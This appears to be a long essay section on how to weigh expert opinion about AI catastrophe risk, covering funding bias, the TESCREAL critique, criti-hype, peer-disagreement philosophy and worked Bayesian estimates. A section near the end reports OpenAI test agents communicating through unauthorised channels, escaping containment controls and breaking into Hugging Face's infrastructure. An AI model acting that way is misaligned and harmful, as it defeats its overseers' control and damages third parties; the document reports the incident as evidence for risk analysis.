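Researchers have measured the influence of funders much more carefully in medicine than in AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, which is known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials by who paid for them. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual checks for bad methods didn't explain the difference.

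Other studies suggest that the effect varies with the kind of research.

- **Famous trials.** *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.
- **Animal experiments.** In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about these cholesterol drugs, compared with 21 of 28 others. Yet the studies without industry money had measured larger benefits.
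- **Economic models.** According to *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, every study that a drug company sponsored found its statin good value for money.
- **Reviews of other people's research.** *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that three of four reviews paid for by makers of artificial sweeteners reported favourable results about sweeteners and body weight, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. With only four sponsored reviews, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 127.

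These results suggest that sponsors may have more influence when researchers have more room for judgement, as in models and literature reviews. Estimates of AI catastrophe involve more judgement than almost any medical study. The animal experiments also show that a sponsor's influence can appear in a study's conclusions but not in its measurements, so it is worth reading the measurements too.

We can use the Cochrane figure to estimate how a bias of this size would affect AI research. If 60% of independent studies reach a favourable conclusion, then about 80% of sponsored studies do (1.34 times as many), so sponsorship turns half of the unfavourable conclusions into favourable ones. Suppose that independent safety researchers would call AI a serious danger 60% of the time in the high-risk world and 20% of the time in the low-risk world. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the overall risk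 is 7.9%. If donors' influence converts half of those who would have disagreed, the percentages become 80% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the risk falls to 4.3%.

This may be too harsh. A drug company sells the drug it is testing, while a charitable donor earns nothing if AI turns out to be dangerous. Drug companies may also sponsor trials of the treatments that already look most promising, so their money may not have caused the whole difference. But donors who believe in the danger will tend to fund people who agree.

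### The ideologies behind general AI

Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, think that profit can't fully explain why companies try to build AGI. They point to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these ideologies share the hope that technology will let people transform the human species and spread into space. They trace this hope to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and argue that AI developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harm.

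Torres explained in the podcast how the same ideas produce fear. Believers think AGI will be the most important invention in history, so they expect it to bring utopia if its values are right and kill everyone if they are wrong. Torres said that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI now. The founders of DeepMind, for example, took part in the movement before they started the company.

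An ideology like this could make people expect extinction whatever the evidence. Someone who is certain that AI will be either wonderful or fatal won't consider that it might be useful but somewhat disappointing. If this explained most of the worry, people who don't share the ideology should see little danger. But the AI Impacts surveys reached thousands of ordinary machine-learning researchers, and even those who had hardly thought about the question gave a median probability of 5%. Torres also says that many people at AI companies reject these ideas or don't know about them, so the ideology is a poor explanation for those people's warnings.

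A strange motive can also lead to a correct result. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, was a cosmist who wanted humanity to settle in space. His equation is correct, and engineers could test it by launching rockets. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in the same way, and people's motives for making a claim matter more when the claim is harder to test.

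If Gebru and Torres are right about the history, AI may even be more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. Torres says the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started. Ideology would then explain why companies are building these systems, but it wouldn't make the systems any less real. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to give up on AGI and work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. They reject the ideas of people who fear extinction, but agree with many of them that companies shouldn't be trying to build AGI now.

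### Hype, expectations and power

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The software can't do this, because people don't express emotions uniformly. By describing it as accurate, the senator repeated its makers' sales pitch. A law based on his fear might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants, where it would do harm because it doesn't work.

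Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the same idea to warnings about extinction. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also criticises progressive academics for studying the latest hyped technologies when older ones cause most of the actual harm, so his charge could apply to some AI ethicists as well as to people who fear extinction.

Whether a warning is criti-hype depends on who has confirmed the abilities it assumes. Emotion recognition fails when independent scientists examine it. Language models have more often done better than outsiders expected. Forecasters, for example, gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal performance in mathematics, which models then achieved. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a real incident, not a marketing claim. The charge of criti-hype is more plausible for claims that nobody outside the companies can check, such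 as an executive's promise of superintelligence within two years. Anyone whose estimate of the risk depends mostly on such promises should lower it.

Sociologists who study expectations in science describe a related process, in which a forecast helps to create the evidence for itself. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers then planned their factories around the prediction, which helped it come true. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes how technology, media coverage, public opinion and regulation influence one another in AI. Applied to AI risk, the process might go like this:

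1. Researchers warn that AI could become catastrophic.
2. Donors pay for research on the problem.
3. The money creates jobs, courses and conferences.
4. Journalists and politicians take the growth of the field as a sign that the danger is real.
5. Donors see the attention and give more.

No step in this process requires anyone to discover anything about AI. The process probably explains part of the field's growth before about 2022, when researchers had theoretical arguments but few relevant experiments. But fears of this kind tend to fade when no evidence supports them. In the early 2000s, people worried that tiny self-copying machines would turn the Earth into "grey goo". In 2004, Britain's Royal Society found no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future, and interest declined.

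Worry about AI has instead grown as people have observed the behaviour they feared. Worried researchers designed some of the tests that produced these observations, so their expectations may have influenced what they looked for. Expectations are a weaker explanation for the case of OpenAI's escaped agents, because nobody designed their test to show that they would attack a real company.

In *Prophecy* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are often exercises of power. A forecast about society can affect the outcome by changing what people do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the rain. If an executive convinces the public that superintelligence is inevitable, investors may fund it and voters may stop asking whether anyone should build it. Forecasts of disaster can similarly persuade governments to give a few experts more authority.

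This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a forecast, but it applies to reassuring forecasts too. It also explains public statements better than private ones. Researchers gain no influence by answering an AI Impacts survey, yet about half of those who did gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. They could have picked up that figure from powerful people, in which case the survey would partly measure those people's influence.

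### The same test for sceptics

Sceptics have donors, employers and rivals too, so their calm needs the same correction. If social causes have a c of 50%, the formula above, with the percentages reversed, would give a calm group a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which lowers the overall risk from 3.5% to 2.4%. Without social causes, the ratio would be 0.125 and the risk would fall to 0.9%.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, measured how much academics depend on large technology companies. They examined the websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and recorded each professor's ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These ties were grants, awards, past jobs and support during graduate study.

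| Professors with enough public information | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie, including past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% includes any professor who had done even one summer internship as a student. Of the 267 professors, 118 published too little information to classify their direct funding, so the true share who received it could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The 58% for ethics authors is the same as the share for AI researchers in general, which suggests that companies were funding AI research as a whole and not singling out ethics. The four universities are unusually rich and famous, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

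Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies with the tobacco industry, though they don't accuse anyone of dishonesty. The tobacco industry claimed in 1986 to have spent more than $130 million on independent research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science. But the lawyers who controlled the money refused proposals that admitted smoking was dangerous. They preferred projects such as a study of whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer, and most of the money went to questions unrelated to the effects of tobacco.

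The Cochrane review would miss this influence over which questions researchers ask, because it compares only existing studies. In AI, a company may prefer research on how to make software mathematically fair over research on whether anyone should use it.

Company shares give sceptics in industry another incentive to doubt the risk. Employees rarely publish their holdings, so nobody can check whether those with more shares give lower estimates of the risk. If shares had a strong effect, we would expect AI company staff to play down the risk, but more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A few sceptics have also spoken against their employer's interest. Yann LeCun criticised language models for years while Meta, his employer, was spending billions of dollars on them. His doubts now suit the company he has founded to build an alternative, but he clearly didn't invent them to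 help it.

Both sides compete for attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that in June 2023, a month after Hinton announced he was leaving Google, Gebru questioned whether worries about existential risk deserve serious attention. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments don't show how donors or governments divide their money, which is where the rivalry matters most.

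Rivalry would lead ethicists to play down extinction whether AI is dangerous or safe, so their objections are weak evidence of safety. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also notes that sceptics have mostly made their case in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, with hardly any systematic scholarly work. Fewer donors fund such work, so the shortage doesn't mean that sceptics lack good arguments.

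People are quick to notice funding bias in their opponents. Google once dismissed a critical group's research on the grounds that the group received money from Oracle, a competitor. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that they make the same argument about research that Google funds.

### Evidence from outsiders and converts

The best evidence against a purely social explanation would come from people who reached the same view without the community, the money or the ideology. Some did so before any of these existed. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of the "catastrophe" of machines becoming dominant as they grew more efficient. He reasoned that machines can exceed their designers' limitations, which is close to what safety researchers argue today.

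So the basic argument arose without modern donors. But Turing and Wiener weren't completely independent sources, since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots exterminate humanity, dates from 1920. Perhaps people in our culture tend to imagine that their creations will turn on them, and would do so even if those creations were safe. The fact that Turing and Wiener had the idea so early is therefore strong evidence that funding didn't create it, but only weak evidence that it is true.

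Hinton and Bengio are the best-known recent converts. Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but said in 2023 that he no longer believed this. He left Google to talk freely about the danger. Bengio had also paid the danger little attention before that year. Charities worried about AI now support LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025, but that money can't have caused him to change his mind because it came afterwards. Both men were also casting doubt on the value of their own life's work, which people are usually reluctant to do.

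The strength of these conversions as evidence depends on how we chose the examples. Suppose each of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award had a 50% chance of becoming alarmed in the high-risk world and a 20% chance in the low-risk world. The chance that at least two would become alarmed is then 50% in the first world and about 10% in the second, a likelihood ratio of almost 5. But if people would have been just as impressed by any two converts among the 100 most famous AI researchers, we would almost certainly find two in either world, and the ratio would be about 1. The calculation also assumes that the researchers formed their views independently, but Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades, so one may have influenced the other.

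Some people have moved in the opposite direction. Torres, for example, spent ten years in the movement, partly working on AI safety, and is now one of its harshest critics. Leaving a community after ten years is hard, as is coming to regret a career in AI. But Torres mostly criticizes the movement's values and its vision of utopia, so the criticism isn't clear evidence that AI is safe.

Nobody has systematically counted the people who became worried about AI risk and those who stopped worrying. A researcher could track AI experts' risk estimates and sources of income for several years. If estimates rose just as much among people who had never received money from safety donors or AI companies, funding would be a poor explanation for the increase. The study would need a sponsor with no preference about the result.

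## Updating one's own estimate

Experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Even among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024, a quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Because of this spread, Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. Philosophers have debated a general form of his question, which is how far people should change their minds when someone at least as well placed to judge disagrees with them.

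### When equally good judges disagree

Two friends watch a close horse race. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B won. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that if they had expected to be equally good at judging such races, each should now think they have a 50% chance of being right. He calls this the equal weight view. It applies to "epistemic peers", people you would expect to be right as often as you are when you disagree.

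Suppose instead that you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed with someone about which horse won a race. After 100 disagreements, you could conclude that you had been right in about 70 of them and must be the better judge, without ever checking which horse won. Elga thinks this is absurd.

The circumstances of a disagreement can still favour one side. Elga discusses a case from David Christensen, a philosopher also sympathetic to splitting the difference. Two friends work out what each owes for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The one who got $28 can reasonably suspect that the friend made a mistake, because an answer that seems absurd is usually wrong. But if the friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each has been wrong in about half of such cases before, they should return to 50% confidence in their own answers. Likewise, people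 who put AI risk near zero and people who put it near 100% often find each other's estimates absurd, in which case the sense of absurdity favours neither side.

The equal weight view seems to require people to give up their opinions on every controversial subject. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as peers on such subjects. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann sets aside her views on all these questions, she has no clear basis for judging Beth's reliability.

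AI specialists are often in Ann's position. A researcher who expects advanced systems to seek power and one who doesn't will probably also disagree about how training shapes a system's goals and how well governments would respond. Elga's reply therefore lets both keep their estimates, but it also means his rule gives specialists the least guidance where they disagree most. A layperson with no views on the related questions can't use this reply to ignore either researcher.

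In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) argues that Elga's rule gives too little weight to the reasons behind an opinion. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and recognises that the proof is sound. A respected colleague examines it and wrongly declares it unsound. Kelly thinks the mathematician should become somewhat less confident, but not as unsure as if there were no proof.

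Kelly treats an opinion as evidence, just as a chemist treats the colour of litmus paper as evidence of whether a liquid is an acid. On his "total evidence view", a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what other people think of it, since it would be odd to let two people's opinions count for everything and the other evidence for nothing. When many peers independently reach the same answer, their opinions can outweigh almost any argument. Elga agrees that if 99 people as good at arithmetic as you all get the same answer and yours is different, you should accept theirs.

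Experts on AI risk are far from independent of one another, so even a large majority of them shouldn't completely outweigh the arguments. But no argument about AI catastrophe is nearly as strong as a mathematical proof, so specialists who feel sure of their own reasoning should still move their estimates towards those of their colleagues.

Kelly also thinks that the same evidence can justify slightly different levels of confidence. This might allow two careful people to settle on 2% and 3%, but it can't explain how both 0.1% and 99% could be reasonable.

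### When the other person knows more

Deferring to someone can mean relying on their information, their judgement or both. In Elga's example, if a weather forecaster has all your information and more, and reasons well, you should adopt her probability of rain. But if she says 5% without knowing that you have been seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew.

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for a stronger kind of deference. If you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out yourself, she says, the authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

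A medical example shows why her view is attractive. Suppose a doctor is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 90% of the time and a patient 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right six times out of seven. A patient who overrules the doctor whenever their own reasons feel strong will usually make things worse, unless they can recognise the cases in which the doctor is wrong.

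Even so, Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that something was wrong with her, which you could do only if you had kept some judgement of your own. AI catastrophe also lacks an authority with a proven record. Whether someone who lets an expert's judgement replace their own ends up worried depends on whether they pick Hinton or LeCun, and Zagzebski's rule gives no way to choose between them. The rule works better for smaller questions, such as whether a model can find flaws in software, where a layperson can sensibly let an engineer's judgement replace their own.

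### When a whole field disagrees

Gregory Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that you should give your own view of an argument no more weight than the view of anyone equally expert. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, and they are equally good at identifying trees. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because the two estimates are the same evidence for them as for the outsider.

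His practical rule is to find the people best qualified to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. An amateur who has studied a divided field for months shouldn't take sides, because learning that one more amateur had done so wouldn't change any outsider's mind. Specialists should count their own view as one among their colleagues'. If they think they have a new argument, they should predict how much it would move their colleagues, then publish it to test the prediction.

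The rule is hard to apply if people choose the wrong group. Lewis gives the example of astronomers who once thought space travel was infeasible. They knew what acceleration a spacecraft would need, but rocket scientists were the experts on whether anyone could produce it. As a compromise, he suggests that people work out for themselves which considerations matter, then defer to the relevant experts on each. For AI risk, this would mean asking each group mainly about the part of the question it knows best.

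Yudkowsky, in *Inadequate Equilibria*, asks when people can expect to spot failures that established institutions have missed. He argues that incentives sometimes stop even clever experts from finding or acting on the truth. He uses Japan's central bank as an example, arguing that an amateur could reasonably side with economists who thought its policy was badly wrong.

Yudkowsky also thinks that strict modesty requires people to ignore what they know about themselves. Dreamers often believe they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, and you ignored all other evidence, you would have to conclude that you had a one-in-three chance of dreaming now. But you have much more evidence than that. He thinks people should spend most of their time on the question itself, and less on who is reliable. He doesn't always trust himself, though. He became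 much more reluctant to disagree with one colleague after a long disagreement in which she understood his reasons, still disagreed and turned out to be right.

Lewis asks people who think they know better than the experts how they are better. If they show that the experts have a bias, they must also show that they don't share it themselves, and that it outweighs everything else the experts know. He thinks even good contrarians are wrong more often than right. In a discussion below the essay, he credits Yudkowsky's community with one big success, on AI, and little else.

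The community took AI seriously early, and that success deserves some weight here, but it doesn't show that the community's highest estimates of the risk are right.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the question of when someone may act as if they know better than leading experts has obsessed him as much as it has Yudkowsky. Philosophers haven't settled the question. Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject, so people who follow it should apparently become less confident in it. Lewis admits that most philosophers who study knowledge reject views like his, so he makes an exception for modesty itself, though he concedes that the exception is inelegant.

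### What laypeople and specialists should do

When experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, the positions lead to different advice.

| Position | Layperson | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (Elga, Christensen) | Weight experts by how likely they seemed to be right before they answered | Give peers the same weight as yourself, but not people you expect to be wrong |
| Total evidence (Kelly) | Rely mainly on the range of opinions, plus any arguments you can judge | Move towards your colleagues, but not necessarily halfway |
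| Authority (Zagzebski) | Adopt the authority's view where there is a clear authority | Defer on subjects outside your field |
| Modesty (Lewis) | Take a middle estimate and hold it loosely | Do the same, and publish the argument that makes you disagree |
| Own judgement (Yudkowsky) | Study the arguments, and depart from experts where you can explain their error | Trust your own reasoning where its results have been good |

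None of this advice supports a layperson adopting an estimate near 0% or 100% just because one expert holds it. The differences matter more for specialists. Suppose a specialist puts the risk at 40% after years of study, while most of her colleagues say about 5%. Lewis would have her move close to 5%, and Kelly would have her settle somewhere in between. Elga's answer depends on whether she regards those colleagues as peers, and Yudkowsky might let her stay near 40% if she could explain what they had missed.

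The two-world model is closest to Kelly's position because it combines opinions with the rest of the evidence. An assessor who prefers another position can still use the model, but would choose different likelihood ratios.

Laypeople who can't judge the arguments about extinction can sometimes check earlier, simpler predictions about AI. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander recalls a 2022 debate, when language models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum easily. A reader needs no expertise to see who was right, but Alexander chose the example, and it concerns AI's abilities rather than its dangers.

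### Screening off

An expert's opinion usually becomes less informative once you have examined the evidence behind it. Statisticians say that the evidence "screens off" the opinion if, once you know the evidence, learning the opinion would no longer change your estimate. To find out how much an opinion adds, an assessor can calculate its likelihood ratio again with the evidence taken as known:

remaining ratio = P(opinion given H and the evidence) / P(opinion given L and the evidence)

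Suppose an experiment would produce an alarming result with 60% probability in the high-risk world and 20% in the low-risk world. An expert who knows only about this experiment would be worried 90% of the time if the result is alarming and 10% of the time if it isn't.

1. **Someone who hears only that the expert is worried** gets a ratio of 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) over 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 2.2. The overall risk rises from 3.5% to 6.4%.
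2. **Someone who sees only the result** gets a ratio of 60% over 20%, or 3, and the risk rises to 7.9%.
3. **Someone who sees the result and then hears the expert** should stay at 7.9%. The expert would be worried 90% of the time after such a result in either world, so the remaining ratio is 1.

An assessor who multiplied 3 by 2.2 would reach about 13%, because they would have counted the experiment twice.

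The expert's opinion can still add evidence if she knows more or judges better than the reader. She may have seen unpublished tests, or be able to tell that an apparent flaw in the experiment doesn't matter. If she would then be worried 90% of the time in the high-risk world and 75% in the low-risk world, the remaining likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the risk rises from 7.9% to 9.3%. A layperson who has only skimmed the experiment has understood little of the evidence behind her opinion, and so should still give that opinion much of its original weight.

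### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what happened when it tested how well its agents could attack computer systems. To measure the most they could do, it used fewer safeguards than its public products have. Business Standard reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got around the controls meant to contain them, gained access to the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

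Before July, outsiders who heard an OpenAI researcher worry about agents escaping their restrictions had to guess what the researcher had seen. Now they can read published accounts of what the agents did. Suppose an assessor thinks a public incident like this was 60% likely in the high-risk world and 30% likely in the low-risk world, where a badly isolated test could also lead to a break-in. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the assessor's estimate of the overall risk from 3.5% to 5.9%.

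The incident gives the outsider reason for more concern, but it also makes staff warnings less informative, because many employees would be alarmed by it in either world. If warnings that would have had a ratio of 1.5 without the incident now have a ratio of 1.1, the estimated risk rises only to 6.3%. An assessor who still used 1.5 would reach 7.9%.

Business Standard partly attributes the AI leaders' calls for restraint in September to this change in the evidence. Amodei, for example, saw little sense in slowing AI development in 2023, when he thought models couldn't yet work coherently as autonomous agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. To the extent that the break-ins changed his mind, his new view is little additional evidence for someone who has already read about them.

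Other parts of his warning go further than the published reports. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also warned that, without enough safeguards, AI could within six to 12 months be able to direct swarms of agents to take over large parts of the internet. These claims can still add evidence for a reader who already knows about the incident, because they may depend on internal results or on his judgement of what the break-ins imply.

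Screening off applies equally to reassuring opinions. If a security expert calls the break-in an ordinary failure of isolation based only on the published reports, that opinion adds little evidence beyond the reports. It adds more if the expert has investigated many similar failures and can explain why this one was no worse.

Respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey answered about 19 months before the attack, so they can't have been reacting to it. An assessor should therefore discount September's warnings much more than the survey.

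### A full assessment

A hypothetical assessor starts with a 10% credence in the high-risk world, before taking any survey, institution or warning into account. Based on the earlier sections, she chooses a ratio of 2 for the surveys, 1.2 for safety teams and other institutions, and 1.5 for staff warnings. She leaves out the Hugging Face incident for now.

Her odds on the high-risk world start at 1 to 9. The surveys raise them to 2 to 9, the institutions to 2.4 to 9 and the warnings to 3.6 to 9. This gives a credence of 28.6%, and the overall risk is

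0.286 × 30% + 0.714 × 0.5% = 8.9%

But this calculation treats the three signals as independent. If the warnings add nothing to the surveys' finding that many AI researchers are worried, their remaining ratio is 1 and the risk is 6.7%. The right figure is probably between the two. The survey reached few people at the leading companies, so warnings from those people add some information, but they come from the same profession and draw on many of the same arguments. A remaining ratio of 1.2 would give 7.7%.

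A sceptic and a believer could assign very different likelihood ratios to the same signals. The sceptic might think that researchers would give high risk estimates and companies would have safety teams whether or not AI is dangerous. The believer might think that so much concern would be very surprising if AI were safe.

| Assessor | Surveys | Institutions | Staff warnings | Combined ratio | Overall risk |
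|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle view, signals independent | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8.9% |
| Middle view, warnings repeat surveys | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 6.7% |
| Sceptic | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.3% |
| Believer | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 18 | 20% |

The assessor can now add the incident. If she gives it a ratio of 2 and reduces the ratio for the warnings from 1.5 to 1.1, the combined ratio is 2 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 2, or about 5.3, and the risk is 11.4%. If she forgets to reduce the ratio for the warnings, she gets 13.6%. She should leave the incident out if it was one of her reasons for starting at 10%.

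### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes to the 8.9%. Each signal's ratio ranges from the sceptic's value to the believer's.

| Input | Low value | Overall risk | High value | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for institutions | 1.0 | 7.9% | 1.5 | 10.3% |
| Ratio for staff warnings | 1.1 | 7.2% | 3 | 13.6% |
| Ratio for surveys | 1.2 | 6.2% | 4 | 13.6% |
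| Starting credence in the high-risk world | 1% | 1.5% | 30% | 18.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe in the high-risk world | 10% | 3.2% | 80% | 23.2% |

Among the three signals, surveys matter slightly more than staff warnings, and institutions matter least. The chance of catastrophe in the low-risk world hardly matters, since lowering it from 0.5% to zero would reduce the result only to 8.6%. These comparisons depend on the range used for each input. For someone who is sure that the starting credence lies between 8% and 12%, the survey ratio matters more than the starting credence.

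For most people, though, the starting credence is very uncertain, and it can affect the final estimate more than all the signals combined. Someone who starts at 1% and accepts all the believer's ratios ends up at 5.0%, while someone who starts at 30% and accepts the sceptic's ratios ends up at 11.2%. Two such people disagree mainly because of their starting credences, which they may never discuss if they argue only about the meaning of open letters.

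The starting credence should come from arguments and direct evidence about AI, such as whether capable systems tend to seek power and how easily people could stop them. It shouldn't come from experts' estimates, because the survey ratio already accounts for them. People who can't judge the arguments should try several starting credences and see whether their decision changes. At a threshold of 0.2%, the government rule discussed earlier is justified under every combination of the starting credences and ratios above. If the rule were justified only above 5%, the decision could depend on the starting credence.

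### Common errors

One person's belief can appear as several pieces of evidence, but it should be counted only once. For example, an Anthropic researcher might answer the AI Impacts survey, work on a safety team, sign *Pacing the Frontier* and publicly agree with Coxon. If that researcher's belief warrants a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the estimate of overall risk should rise to 4.7%. Counting the belief four times would give a ratio of about 5 and an estimate of 11.1%.

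People can also make this mistake when they defer to one another. Suppose Adam, Beatrice and Charlie first estimate a probability at 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%. If Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing Adam, an outsider who averages the latest figures gets 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. Lewis recommends that people distinguish their "credence by my lights" from their credence after considering everyone else's. A specialist who does this might say, "My own reasoning gives 40%, but I think 10% is more likely to be right." An outsider should combine the first kind of number, which here is the 40%.

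Deference can also slow a whole group. A commenter on Lewis's essay described simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. Individual guesses were usually most accurate when people relied about 78% on that average and the rest on their own observation. But the more people deferred, the more slowly the group approached the right answer. The commenter had not published the simulations, and the results depend on their assumptions.

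**Reading silence as reassurance.** Silence is reassuring only if people would probably speak when alarmed. Suppose a company's staff would warn the public with 10% probability in the high-risk world and 5% in the low-risk world. Their silence then has a probability of 90% in the high-risk world and 95% in the low-risk world, so it lowers the overall risk estimate only from 3.5% to 3.3%. The researchers who spoke up after Coxon resigned show that staff can be alarmed long before they say so in public.

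Journalists and readers remember the most extreme credentialed experts, such as the professor who puts the risk at 99.9% or the prizewinner who puts it at zero. If a thousand honest experts make estimates scattered around the truth, the highest and lowest will probably be among the least accurate. An extreme expert may have noticed something the others missed, which is a reason to look for their argument but not to adopt their number.

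If half of the experts put the risk at 0.1% and half put it at 20%, an outsider who can't tell which half is right would average the two to about 10%. Someone who ignores the danger because experts disagree is acting as if the lower half were certainly right. Lewis's advice to have little confidence in any answer also applies to the answer "there is no risk".

A reader of Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will act, leaving a risk of 0.5%, and a 20% chance that they won't, leaving a risk of 8%. The forecaster's overall estimate is 2%. A government that uses this 2% as a reason not to act has misread the forecast, because the same forecaster would put the risk without action at 8%.
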